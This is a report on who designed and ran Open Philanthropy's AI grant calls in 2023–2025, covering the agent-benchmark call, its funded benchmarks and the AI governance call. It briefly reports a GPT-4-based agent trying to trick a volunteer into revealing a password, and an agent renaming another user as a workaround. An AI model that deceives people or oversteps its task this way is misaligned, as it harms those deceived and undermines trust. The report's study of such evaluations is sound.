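# Who designed and ran Open Philanthropy's AI requests for proposals, 2023–2025

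## Who was in charge of AI grants at Open Philanthropy when the calls went out?

Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Between November 2023 and February 2025 it issued open calls for AI work in three areas. Ajeya Cotra launched the first, on benchmarks for AI agents, and then led the grants for technical AI safety, research on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Luke Muehlhauser led the team behind the 2024 call on AI governance, the laws, company policies, standards and international arrangements that steer AI. Peter Favaloro had taken over the technical team by the time it issued the 2025 call on technical AI safety.

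The evidence of Cotra's role is more direct than that for Muehlhauser and Favaloro. She has described launching her call herself, with several colleagues working on it part-time. Muehlhauser and Favaloro ran the teams responsible, but this does not establish who wrote the calls or signed the announcements.

### The grantmaker and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still supplies most of its money. When Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that other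 donors accounted for about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself mainly to attract more of those other donors. The old name had also caused confusion. In a forum notice, Coefficient Giving mentioned journalists who had come to meetings thinking Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI.

### How an application becomes a grant

A request for proposals, or call, is a public invitation to apply for grants on stated topics. Applicants usually start with a short expression of interest, and staff invite the promising ones to send a full proposal. A grant investigator, usually someone on the team that issued the call, then examines the proposal and recommends whether to fund it.

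Calls for proposals are the exception at Open Philanthropy. It said that its ordinary process had no standard application and rarely involved formal proposals. Most investigations began with an hour's conversation, and they typically took one to three months and between two and ten hours of the applicant's time. An investigator who found the case strong wrote it up for senior leadership, who discussed it with the investigator and decided whether to give "conditional approval", often within two weeks. After that approval, Open Philanthropy formally recommended the grant to an outside funder such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which ran its own legal checks and paid.

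That last step almost never changed the outcome. Of more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, the funders made over 99.5%, and most of the rest were canceled at the grantee's request. The step did take time, with a median wait in 2023 between conditional approval and payment of 25 days for a US nonprofit and 52 for a university.

The investigator and the leaders who read the write-up make the main decisions. Program officers, the staff who run a grant portfolio, have some discretion. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, at least 90% of an officer's grantmaking should be work that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more about it. Up to 10% can skip that test and go through a much shorter approval process. Leadership changed the approval process for the 2025 technical call so that the team could move faster, according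 to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### Two AI teams

By the autumn of 2023 technical safety and governance were separate teams with separate heads. In its hiring notice that season, Open Philanthropy (2023) advertised jobs on both, and on three neighboring teams for biosecurity, the comparison of causes, and "capacity building", which supports people who want to work on catastrophic risks. (The capacity-building team issued calls of its own in 2024. They are not among the calls at issue here.)

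| Team | Who led it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Daniel Dewey | Early years, until about 2020 |
| Technical AI safety | Nick Beckstead | About 2020 to 2021 |
| Technical AI safety | No single lead; Holden Karnofsky and Asya Bergal shared the grants | 2021 to 2022 |
| Technical AI safety | Ajeya Cotra | First grants in late 2022; regular portfolio from about January 2023; until 2024 |
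| Technical AI safety | Peter Favaloro | Late 2024 onward |
| AI governance | Luke Muehlhauser | By October 2023, and still in 2026 |

Cotra set out the early history in October 2023 while answering questions under a hiring post, *New roles on my team* (2023), but she was unsure about some of the dates. Dewey led the program at first. Catherine Olsson had joined by around 2019, and by 2020 or 2021 Beckstead was running the team, managing Dewey and Olsson along with half of Bergal's working time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other jobs in 2021.

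Nobody replaced them for a while. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, handled the bigger grants, such as those to the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Bergal handled the smaller ones. Karnofsky then moved to direct work on AI risk, and Bergal began working full-time on capacity building.

### The precedent: the 2021 alignment call

Bergal's work in the interim included a call for proposals that Beckstead had started. Cotra did not give its title, but her description fits *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, which Bergal posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 October 2021. Bergal and Beckstead share the byline on every part. Jacob Steinhardt joined them on the part about measuring risks, Owain Evans on the part about truthful AI, and Cotra, a year before she made her first grant, on the part about human feedback.

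The call sought work on alignment, the problem of building very capable AI systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended. It was for projects using deep learning, the large neural networks behind modern AI. Under Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, applicants could ask for up to $1 million over at most two years, in four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks;
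- better ways of training systems on human feedback, especially for tasks that people find hard to judge;
- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network;
- truthful and honest AI.

Applicants sent a project description of two to five pages without first submitting an expression of interest. The description explained how the result would reduce the chance of people losing control to AI systems, and staff promised to examine that explanation critically. They planned to screen the proposals by late February 2022 and decide by late March.

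The awards totaled $14,459,002, and Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates them to April 2022. The first list had 24 recipients, most of them university researchers. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy raised the total to $15,700,072. Its revised list adds three academics and drops four people who were listed without an institution.

This was a lot of money for a program without a head. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022. If her figure and the April total count the same awards, one call made up more than half of the year's technical giving. The person who started that call had since left, and the person who finished it was moving to another team.

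### Cotra takes over

Cotra joined in July 2016 as a research analyst, according to Open Philanthropy's staff page *Ajeya Cotra*, and for six years she did only research. She began making grants because of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's foundation had promised money to hundreds of people who now stood to lose it, and Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for them. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra recalled making about 50 grants in roughly six weeks.

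She gave two different dates for becoming head of the technical program. In October 2023 she wrote that she had been "presiding over a more normal program area" since about late January of that year. In the interview two years later, she said she took responsibility for the whole portfolio in late 2023. The earlier account is probably more reliable, since she wrote it at the time. The difference hardly matters for the benchmarks call, which went out in November 2023, because Open Philanthropy's October announcement of a staff question-and-answer session already listed her as the person who "leads our work on technical AI safety".

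Cotra led very few people. In a hiring post of 19 October 2023, she said she thought her team was probably more short-staffed than any neighboring team, and described herself as the only person whose main job was funding technical research. Max Nadeau had joined through a private hiring round that she began early in 2023. Cotra had recommended about $25 million in grants so far that year, roughly as much as in all of 2022, and thought the amount could "pretty readily double or more" with more people. Both years' totals were well above those of the several years before, when the program had more staff.

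The shortage persisted. According to a job notice on the Abundance Network's board, written after the 2025 call, the technical team had three grantmakers. Coefficient Giving said in a 2026 hiring notice that it planned to allocate around $1 billion that year across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks, and still called itself "acutely capacity-constrained".

Cotra also wanted to change how the team chose its grants. She told 80,000 Hours that most decisions between 2015 and 2022 had relied on rules of thumb about whether someone was a good researcher and cared about AI safety. She thought that was reasonable but unsatisfying. She wanted to be able to say which problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed, and how valuable success would be. One objection is that this takes months, during which little money goes out, and that a sensible funder would probably still fund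 a variety of approaches at the end. Cotra agreed with most of this, but said the extra analysis changes the details of decisions and lets a grantmaker work with researchers on the best version of an idea.

She compromised. Renewals and proposals from people the team already knew went through fairly quickly under the old rules of thumb, while the in-depth work went into one bet, which became the benchmarks call. She considered it by far the narrowest and most thoroughly argued technical call Open Philanthropy had issued up to then.

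### Favaloro succeeds her, and Cotra leaves for METR

Cotra began a four-month sabbatical in September 2024. Berger wrote that Favaloro took over the portfolio "in late 2024", after a failed search for a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety. Berger gave no month, and it is unclear who, if anyone, ran the team in the weeks between. Favaloro was in charge by the time of the February 2025 call. He had previously compared causes within Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's staff page *Peter Favaloro* now lists him as Program Director, Technical AI Safety. Nadeau and Jake Mendel are program officers on the team, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a research training program that places fellows there.

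Cotra returned from her sabbatical as an advisor and did not resume running grants. She spent most of 2025 helping Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, work out what the AI grants had achieved and what the strategy should be. She was still a senior advisor on 20 October 2025, when Rob Wiblin recorded the 80,000 Hours interview, and was midway through a work trial at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Coefficient Giving lists her among the staff who left in 2025, so she must have left in the last ten weeks of the year. According to METR's staff page *Ajeya Cotra*, she works there on threat modeling and risk assessment for cases in which people lose control of advanced AI.

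### Muehlhauser and AI governance

Muehlhauser led the governance side throughout this period. He joined in 2015, the year the funder began working on AI safety. Before that he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, one of the oldest groups worried about advanced AI. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Luke Muehlhauser*, he started as a research analyst and later became a senior research analyst, working on subjects from forecasting to animal consciousness. According to Cotra's hiring post, he was leading AI governance and policy in October 2023. His title is now Managing Director, AI Governance & International Policy.

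Muehlhauser's early view of the field helps to explain why the team's first open call came only in 2024. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which he could not say whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favoring AI development in states with lower safety standards. Without knowing which policies would help, Open Philanthropy had little basis for inviting proposals to promote them, and in those years it instead funded academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists.

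### Who oversaw both teams

It is less clear who was in charge above the two team leaders. Karnofsky had run the AI work and managed Cotra. She says he left in 2023, but his farewell, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, suggests a slower exit, since by the time he formally left he had spent about a year on his own AI risk work and was no longer much involved in grantmaking. Cotra recalled that the remaining leaders had less background in AI and less time to argue with her about it. They doubted that her approach was best but let her pursue it, so the benchmarks call was more her own project than its place in the hierarchy would suggest.

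During her sabbatical, Open Philanthropy was looking for a new director for all its work on catastrophic risks. Oehlsen got the job and took on oversight of AI in March 2025, a month after the technical call went out.

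## Who ran the 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents, and what did it pay for?

Ajeya Cotra ran the call. According to the credit at the end of its text, she "largely drafted" it in collaboration with Max Nadeau and Isabel Juniewicz, while Tom Davidson and Javier Prieto helped to form the ideas and investigated potential grants. Thirteen outsiders commented on a draft, including Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who later led one of the largest projects the call funded.

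The call opened in November 2023 and closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants. It was for benchmarks of LLM agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to measure what an AI system can do. An LLM agent is a large language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running code or browsing the web, and returns the results to the model.

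### The disagreement behind the call

Some experts in 2023 expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought narrow tests and anecdotes had inflated the technology's reputation, and expected it to affect a few sectors modestly. The right safety rules depend heavily on which group is right, and Open Philanthropy argued that the tests available then could not settle the question.

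Most of those tests consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot. The few for agents mostly used games or small errands. WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, included canceling an order and finding the café closest to a university library. Even if an agent did all of these tasks perfectly, people would still disagree about how close it was to doing someone's job. The same problem had already appeared in a 2022 forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks, where the skeptical and the worried experts made the same forecasts about scores on popular benchmarks, and debate did little to narrow their disagreement about the risks.

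Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks on which a high score would make a skeptic much more open to the idea that agents could soon automate large parts of important professions or cause a catastrophe, and a low score would reassure a worried expert, at least for a while. Its staff called this goal ambitious.

### What Cotra's team looked for

The team had three priorities, which it called the "three Cs".

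**Construct validity** is a term from psychological testing for how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. The benchmarks were meant to measure the effect agents would soon have on the real world. Chess does badly on this measure because nobody can say what a given playing strength implies about the economy. Tasks from real professions do better. The team did not rule out games but held them to a higher standard.

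**Consequential tasks** are ones whose solution would plainly matter. The call gave the example of telling an AI system to make a million dollars, which Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, had proposed. The working threshold was only that at least one task should take a typical expert in a fairly common and well-paid occupation a few hours or more.

**A continuous scale** means scores rise gradually as models improve, so people get some warning. Several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%. One remedy was to give partial credit. In an earlier experiment, an agent built on GPT-4 had tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the volunteer and wrote a reasonable email, but its fake web page looked unconvincing. A pass-or-fail score would record only the failure, not the steps it did reasonably well. The team said it was unsure how to get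 a smooth scale in practice.

In exchange, applicants could give up several features that benchmark designers usually want. A task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars to run. Humans could do the grading, results could vary between runs, and ten or twenty tasks might be enough. Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $0.3 million and $3 million per project over six months to two years, including computing costs.

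It would not fund the following:

- building better agents, except as a by-product of testing them;
- question-and-answer tests of a language model on its own;
- tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, since the aim was to learn how well agents work when they do not refuse;
- studies of models' values, ethics or fairness;
- useful applications, such as tools for doctors or translators.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed a conflict of interest involving METR, whose task suite it gave applicants as an example. METR had started as a team in the Alignment Research Center, which Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano, founded. Cotra barred METR from applying.

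### The companion call

Cotra first planned a single call, then split it in two. The other half became Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, which covered nearly any other way of finding out what language models do in practice. Cotra again drafted most of the text, this time with Juniewicz and Davidson. Prieto again helped with ideas and grants, but Nadeau is not credited.

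One suggestion was to run randomized trials of whether AI makes people more productive. GitHub had found that its coding assistant cut the time programmers needed to write a simple web server from about two hours to one. Other suggestions included polls of users, interviews with companies that deploy agents, and expert forecasts. The team warned that it would probably reject more of these proposals, because it expected their value to vary more. It closed the companion call in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

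### Seven of the grants

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published notices linking each of these seven grants to the benchmark call. The grants add up to $12.1 million, a little under half of the total.

| Recipient | Project lead | Grant | Subject of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Not named | $2,946,250 | Biology research |
| Stanford University | Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity |
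| New York University | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations |
| Center for Open Science | Not named | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research |
| Princeton University | Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
| Princeton University | Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | AI research and development |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Graham Neubig | $547,452 | Web-based office work |

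The notices do not name the Open Philanthropy employee who investigated each grant, so they do not show which grants Davidson or Prieto handled.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to build semi-autonomous AI scientists, received its grant in March 2024, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. It produced LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology with tasks such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, spotting errors in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences.

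LAB-Bench's format was an odd fit for the call, since it was fairly close to the question-and-answer format that Cotra's team had excluded. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), concedes that the original used multiple-choice answers to make grading easier and gave models the relevant figure instead of making them find it. However, the call's rules allowed tasks that a language model could do alone if the project tested an agent on them.

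**Cybench.** Liang's grant, which Open Philanthropy listed as *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, fits the criteria better. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, in which contestants exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a secret string. The fastest human team's time on each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, provides an objective measure of difficulty. *Cybench* also breaks the tasks into steps so that an agent can earn partial credit. At launch, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance. No model working without guidance solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

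**Princeton's software benchmark.** Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates Narasimhan's award to May 2024. It probably paid for *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a set of 619 programming problems that involve images, drawn from 17 JavaScript projects for things like web design, maps and charts. Its developers ran their experiments on Princeton's servers and thanked Open Philanthropy, Oracle and the National Science Foundation for funding, but did not identify the Open Philanthropy grant. The best system they tried solved 12.2% of the problems.

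The call almost certainly paid for *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024). The paper's subtitle is nearly identical to the call's full title, "benchmarking LLM agents on consequential real-world tasks". Xu, Song and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a grant but don't mention the call. Neubig is the last-named author, and Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* describes a project on the work of software engineers, managers and accountants, which is what the benchmark covers.

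Xu and colleagues built a simulated software company with its own websites, files and chat system, and with coworkers played by a language model. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours making the 175 tasks. The scoring follows the call's advice on partial credit. An agent that finishes a task gets full marks, and one that doesn't gets half its share of the available points, so earning three-quarters of the points without finishing scores 37.5%. The best model in the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Some failures were strange, such as when an agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask a question and renamed another user to match.

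Less public information is available about the other three grants. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes a grant for a second cyber benchmark, built with a partner called New Foundry. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* describes a two-year project on how well models can judge and replicate scientific research. The third grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark*, addressed one of the main worries behind the call, that agents might hugely speed up AI research.

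### Government use, and scores in 2026

The British and American AI safety institutes soon used Cybench and LAB-Bench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations. This is good evidence that the benchmarks were usable and that officials took them seriously, but not that a score ever changed a decision about releasing a model.

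Both benchmarks have since become too easy, at least in large part. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic runs in each of ten attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. AI World reported that Anthropic had already declared the benchmark saturated when it released the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The best score rose from 17.5% to 100% in about twenty months, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because of Anthropic's agent setup and smaller set of tasks.

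Under the call's logic, high scores were supposed to persuade skeptics, so saturation is not necessarily a failure. But a perfect score on Cybench proves less than Cotra's team had hoped. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2025 that Cybench measures only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown software flaws. By the time Mythos Preview got its perfect score, it had also reportedly found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in real systems, and a skeptic would learn more from those than from the benchmark.

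LAB-Bench has lasted a little better. Laurent and colleagues report near-saturated or superhuman scores on several parts of it, including planning DNA cloning experiments, which had been very hard for models. Looking up facts in specialized databases remains difficult for them. The new version by Laurent and colleagues has more than 1,900 tasks, requires open-ended answers and often requires models to find their own sources. Models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

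The published results for TheAgentCompany and SWE-bench Multimodal come from 2025 and 2024 models, respectively. Much stronger agents have since replaced those models, so the low scores don't show what AI can do now.

### Does measuring agents speed up AI?

A good benchmark gives developers a target, and it can attract investment by revealing commercial uses. Cotra conceded most of this objection. In an email that she reproduced in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), she wrote, "I expect this work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI". She also thought that faster progress was harmful, other things being equal, because the world was not ready for very powerful systems.

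She answered that the benefits were larger. If powerful AI was close, better tests would convince more people of it. They would also make it possible to require stricter precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things.

Cotra was worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which is that when any one of many people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them will take it, even if most of the others think it is a mistake. So in the late summer of 2023 she sent her plan to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years, and asked whether the call would do more good than harm. Thirty of them replied.

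| Overall view | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The support was broad but not very confident. Eleven of the thirty said their first reaction was to feel torn. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, provided the money did not go into frontier research on agents. He thought a $5 million training run would be bad, but projects under $1 million would probably be fine. Nate Soares had no idea. He feared that such tests would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they showed that a model was dangerous.

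There are reasons to discount the survey. Cotra picked the recipients, told them that she wanted to launch the call, and controlled a large share of the funding in their field. The replies were not anonymous to her, and one came from her colleague Luke Muehlhauser. But even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, the 25 in favor would still have been a narrow majority of the 47 recipients.

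In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, posted the following summer, the pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer defun (2024) made the more specific complaint that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were themselves developing agents. Narasimhan said his goal was to build intelligent agents. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company making an open-source agent that writes software.

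Cotra's survey was eight months old by then and dealt only with the general objection. Nadeau had come closer to answering this one at the launch webinar in November 2023. As defun noted, he said that grantees would put some effort into a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but that most of the work should go into measurement. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, add that some benchmarks could stay unpublished to limit the risk.

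TheAgentCompany gives the critics some support. Xu and colleagues ran every model they tested on OpenHands, the agent made by Neubig's company, and described its failures, such as getting stuck because it could not close a welcome pop-up. Those descriptions are useful to anyone who wants to improve the product. Xu and colleagues also suspect that models are better at programming than at office work partly because prominent benchmarks had steered developers toward code. If they are right, a benchmark for office work could steer developers toward office work.

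How much this matters depends on what would have happened anyway. AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to build agents for offices, so a $547,452 grant probably didn't change their plans much. The stronger objection may be that the money and staff time could have been better used elsewhere. Cotra had told her respondents to ignore that question, but Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the eleven who were clearly positive, raised it anyway and put the chance that she had something better to do at about 50%.

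The cost was large relative to her program. According to an outside tally in October 2024, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical AI safety grants that year, including about $19 million (68%) for evaluations. That is less than the $25 million from this call alone, so the tally probably missed some grants that were not yet public or classified some differently.

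## Who ran the 2024 AI governance call, and what is known of its grants?

Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance and policy team ran the call, and Julian Hazell, one of the team's grantmakers, announced it on 17 July 2024. It is unclear who wrote the call because, unlike the benchmarks call, it has no drafting credit. Hazell's post, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024), opens with the call's own text, so his byline shows only that he publicized it.

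At least two grants came from the 2024 AI governance call, one of $443,732 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and one of $680,000 to Professor Daniel Kang. It is hard to tell whether most of the team's other grants came through the call.

### The team in July 2024

Hazell had joined in August 2023, after graduate school. According to the staff page *Julian Hazell*, he later led grant investigations in legal research, technical AI governance, talent development, capability evaluations and strategic communications. Several of these areas overlap with the call's subjects, so he probably investigated some of its proposals, but no source lists which ones.

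Most of his colleagues were also new. Trevor Levin had joined in June 2023 and Nick Gabrieli in May 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's staff pages *Trevor Levin* and *Nick Gabrieli*. Catherine Brewer and Will Henshall joined the month the call launched, according to Open Philanthropy's pages *Catherine Brewer* and *Will Henshall*. None of these pages mentions a role in the call.

Muehlhauser later wrote that Levin, Hazell, Gabrieli and Brewer were all early-career hires, and that each had "moved tons of money" and contributed to the team's strategy within 18 months. When the applications began to arrive, the four had been making grants at Open Philanthropy for about a year or less.

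### What the call asked for

Open Philanthropy thought AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, perhaps within 15 years, if people deliberately misused them or lost control of them. It invited work in six areas.

| Subject area | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that define it, from hackers |
| Policy development | Working out a government policy in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out |
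| Frontier company policy | Outside audits of the companies building the most advanced models |
| International AI governance | Improving cooperation among the most important states |
| Law | Liability for harm caused by AI |
| Strategic analysis and threat modeling | Forecasting how soon very powerful AI will arrive |

Exceptional proposals on other subjects could qualify, but only if they dealt with catastrophic risk. The call did not cover the everyday effects of wider AI use. Applicants did not have to agree with Open Philanthropy's AI staff, and the organization expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of them. In a later version of the page, Open Philanthropy called AI governance a bipartisan issue and welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum.

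There were four types of proposal:

- research projects;
- training or mentorship programs;
- general support, which an existing organization can spend as it likes;
- other projects, such as conferences, rewards for finding security flaws, or a database of AI incidents.

The standard was higher for general support than for a single project, and an organization's plans had to resemble what it had already done well. For research, the team preferred experienced people working at a think tank or an academic lab. It suggested judging whether a study was worth doing by asking if any of its likely results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. It discouraged proposals to found new organizations with broad aims.

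Staff judged applications on six criteria:

- **Theory of change:** a plausible account of how the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe.
- **Track record:** success with similar projects, or other signs of promise.
- **Strategic judgment:** sound decisions under uncertainty, explained openly.
- **Project risks:** awareness of the most important ways the project could fail or do harm. A list of every conceivable risk was not what the team wanted.
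- **Cost-effectiveness:** a reasonable budget, counting the time the project would take from other people.
- **Scale:** usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years for a first grant, with a possible larger renewal if the project went well.

Open Philanthropy preferred that other funders pay for anything smaller, though people whom those funders had rejected could still apply.

The expression of interest was supposed to take an hour at most, and staff judged it mainly on the first three criteria. Applicants who passed spent two to six hours on a full proposal. Staff aimed to answer within three weeks at each stage but did not plan to give most applicants feedback on their expressions of interest. Open Philanthropy set no quota and intended to fund, or recommend to other donors, every application above its general bar.

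### Sharing proposals with other donors

More than 20 other philanthropists had told Open Philanthropy that they were worried about catastrophic AI risks and wanted to hear about grants it recommended. Applicants could tick a box allowing staff to share their materials with these donors. Open Philanthropy said that ticking it made applicants "substantially more likely to be funded", because the other donors would probably give more than $50 million to the field in 2024. It estimated that all philanthropy aimed at these risks probably came to less than $200 million a year. If both estimates were right, the other donors supplied more than a quarter of the total.

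The box did not guarantee funding. Each donor gave far less than Open Philanthropy, most were interested in only a narrow range of projects, and as a group they did not act on most of the recommendations they received. Open Philanthropy warned that some proposals it liked would go unfunded, and on the same page it sought more donors, especially people wanting to give away at least $500,000 a year.

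### Too many applications

Open Philanthropy hoped to keep the form open indefinitely, but warned that it might have to pause if it ran short of staff. Within three months, on 16 October 2024, it announced that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the call open but raised the bar, saying it would now reject some proposals that it would previously have taken further.

This was a change from the original plan to support every proposal that was good enough, because a proposal could now fail if nobody had time to examine it. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Hazell recalled regularly seeing proposals that were plausibly above the bar get rejected or wait longer than they should have, mostly for lack of grantmakers. He was writing about his whole time on the team and trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, so he had some reason to emphasize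 the shortage. But Open Philanthropy had already acknowledged the same problem in its October notice.

The 2024 call described the field as "very funding-constrained", but by March 2026 Hazell thought the field was still far from being limited mainly by money.

The call closed on 25 January 2026, a year and a half after it opened. Coefficient Giving said it was closing the call to move staff time toward "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". It expected its total AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026 and thought it would probably issue more governance calls, but had not decided when.

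### The turn to active grantmaking

Muehlhauser had given the reasoning eight weeks earlier in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), which he posted under his forum name, lukeprog. He wrote that after ten years of grants, most activities that might make advanced AI go better still had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. His examples included policy work in neglected countries, software to help AI companies detect and block the theft of model weights, and technology for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty.

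An open call does little about this, since the funder can only choose from the applications it receives. In active grantmaking, staff seek out projects or help to found them. As Muehlhauser described it, they work out what a missing project should look like, find someone suited to running it, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. They then reshape the plan around the founder's strengths and views. This takes much more staff time than judging applications, and he was advertising for a recruiter to help with the search.

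The 2024 call had discouraged proposals for broad new organizations. Muehlhauser's team was now looking for people to start organizations that would fill gaps the team had chosen.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he wrote more bluntly that the team had to close the call to make the shift and would rather have had enough staff for both. He also said that the team now expected powerful AI sooner, which made waiting for the right application less attractive.

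Buhl, a commenter on that post, asked why the team didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly. Buhl also doubted that it was easy to get other people to start projects based on one's ideas, because a vision is hard to convey and the best candidates are usually busy with something equally good. The blogger Scott Alexander also objected, pointing to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He named five organizations that he thought could put another $10 million to good use.

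Muehlhauser replied that a group can have good uses for more money and still fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, and that others were in the queue for renewal. He added that active grantmaking takes far more time and background knowledge than judging applications, which, as far as he knew, is nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. Hazell said funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

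Muehlhauser's argument about gaps is convincing, since faster review doesn't help if nobody has sent a proposal. He is less convincing about the queue, which faster review would shorten. Closing the call was the right choice if the projects that staff helped to found were better than the ones they no longer had time to review. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with active grantmaking, but his post did not name the organizations it produced, so outsiders can't easily check his claim.

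The rest of the organization was also moving toward more proactive grantmaking, which was one of the 2026 goals in Coefficient Giving's annual letter. Coefficient Giving has also set up Tailwind, a program to find and fund founders of AI safety projects, and put out what it described as its first call for founders. The governance team had planned to answer every expression of interest, but Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to answer everyone who responds to the call for founders. Staff automatically filter out submissions that appear to be written by AI.

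Muehlhauser's job has since narrowed. In July 2026 Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, took over US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser had helped recruit him. A future governance call could therefore come from either Muehlhauser's team or Watney's.

### Which grants came from the call

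The Carnegie Endowment's April 2025 grant pays for two years of research, led by Matt Sheehan, on international AI governance and frontier AI companies. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* attributes it to a request for proposals on "the responsible governance of AI". Good Ventures uses the same wording for Kang's grant, which supports two years of work on what benchmarks of AI capabilities measure in theory and in practice. The grants are worth about $222,000 and $340,000 a year, near the bottom of the usual range for a first grant, although Carnegie had received money before.

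A third grant, $500,000 to Speculative Technologies for a 15-week leadership program in AI safety, may have come from the governance call. Open Philanthropy made the grant through a request for proposals, and training was one of the four types of proposal the governance team wanted. But the capacity-building team also funded training and had its own call.

Other grants fit the subject areas but have no call attached to them:

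| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 over two years | General support |
| Tony Blair Institute for Global Change | $636,000 over two years | Papers, roundtables and policy briefings |
| GovAI | $600,000 over three years | General support |
| AI Standards Lab | $200,000 | AI standards and risk management |

The Tony Blair Institute's award came in November 2024, four months after the launch, according to Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. The timing is consistent with a grant made through the call, but this is weak evidence because the team was also making grants by other routes throughout. It told existing grantees to contact their last grant investigator directly, and some of them would never have filled in the form. Open Philanthropy's entries for the Center for Responsible Innovation and GovAI don't establish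 whether those grants came through the call either.

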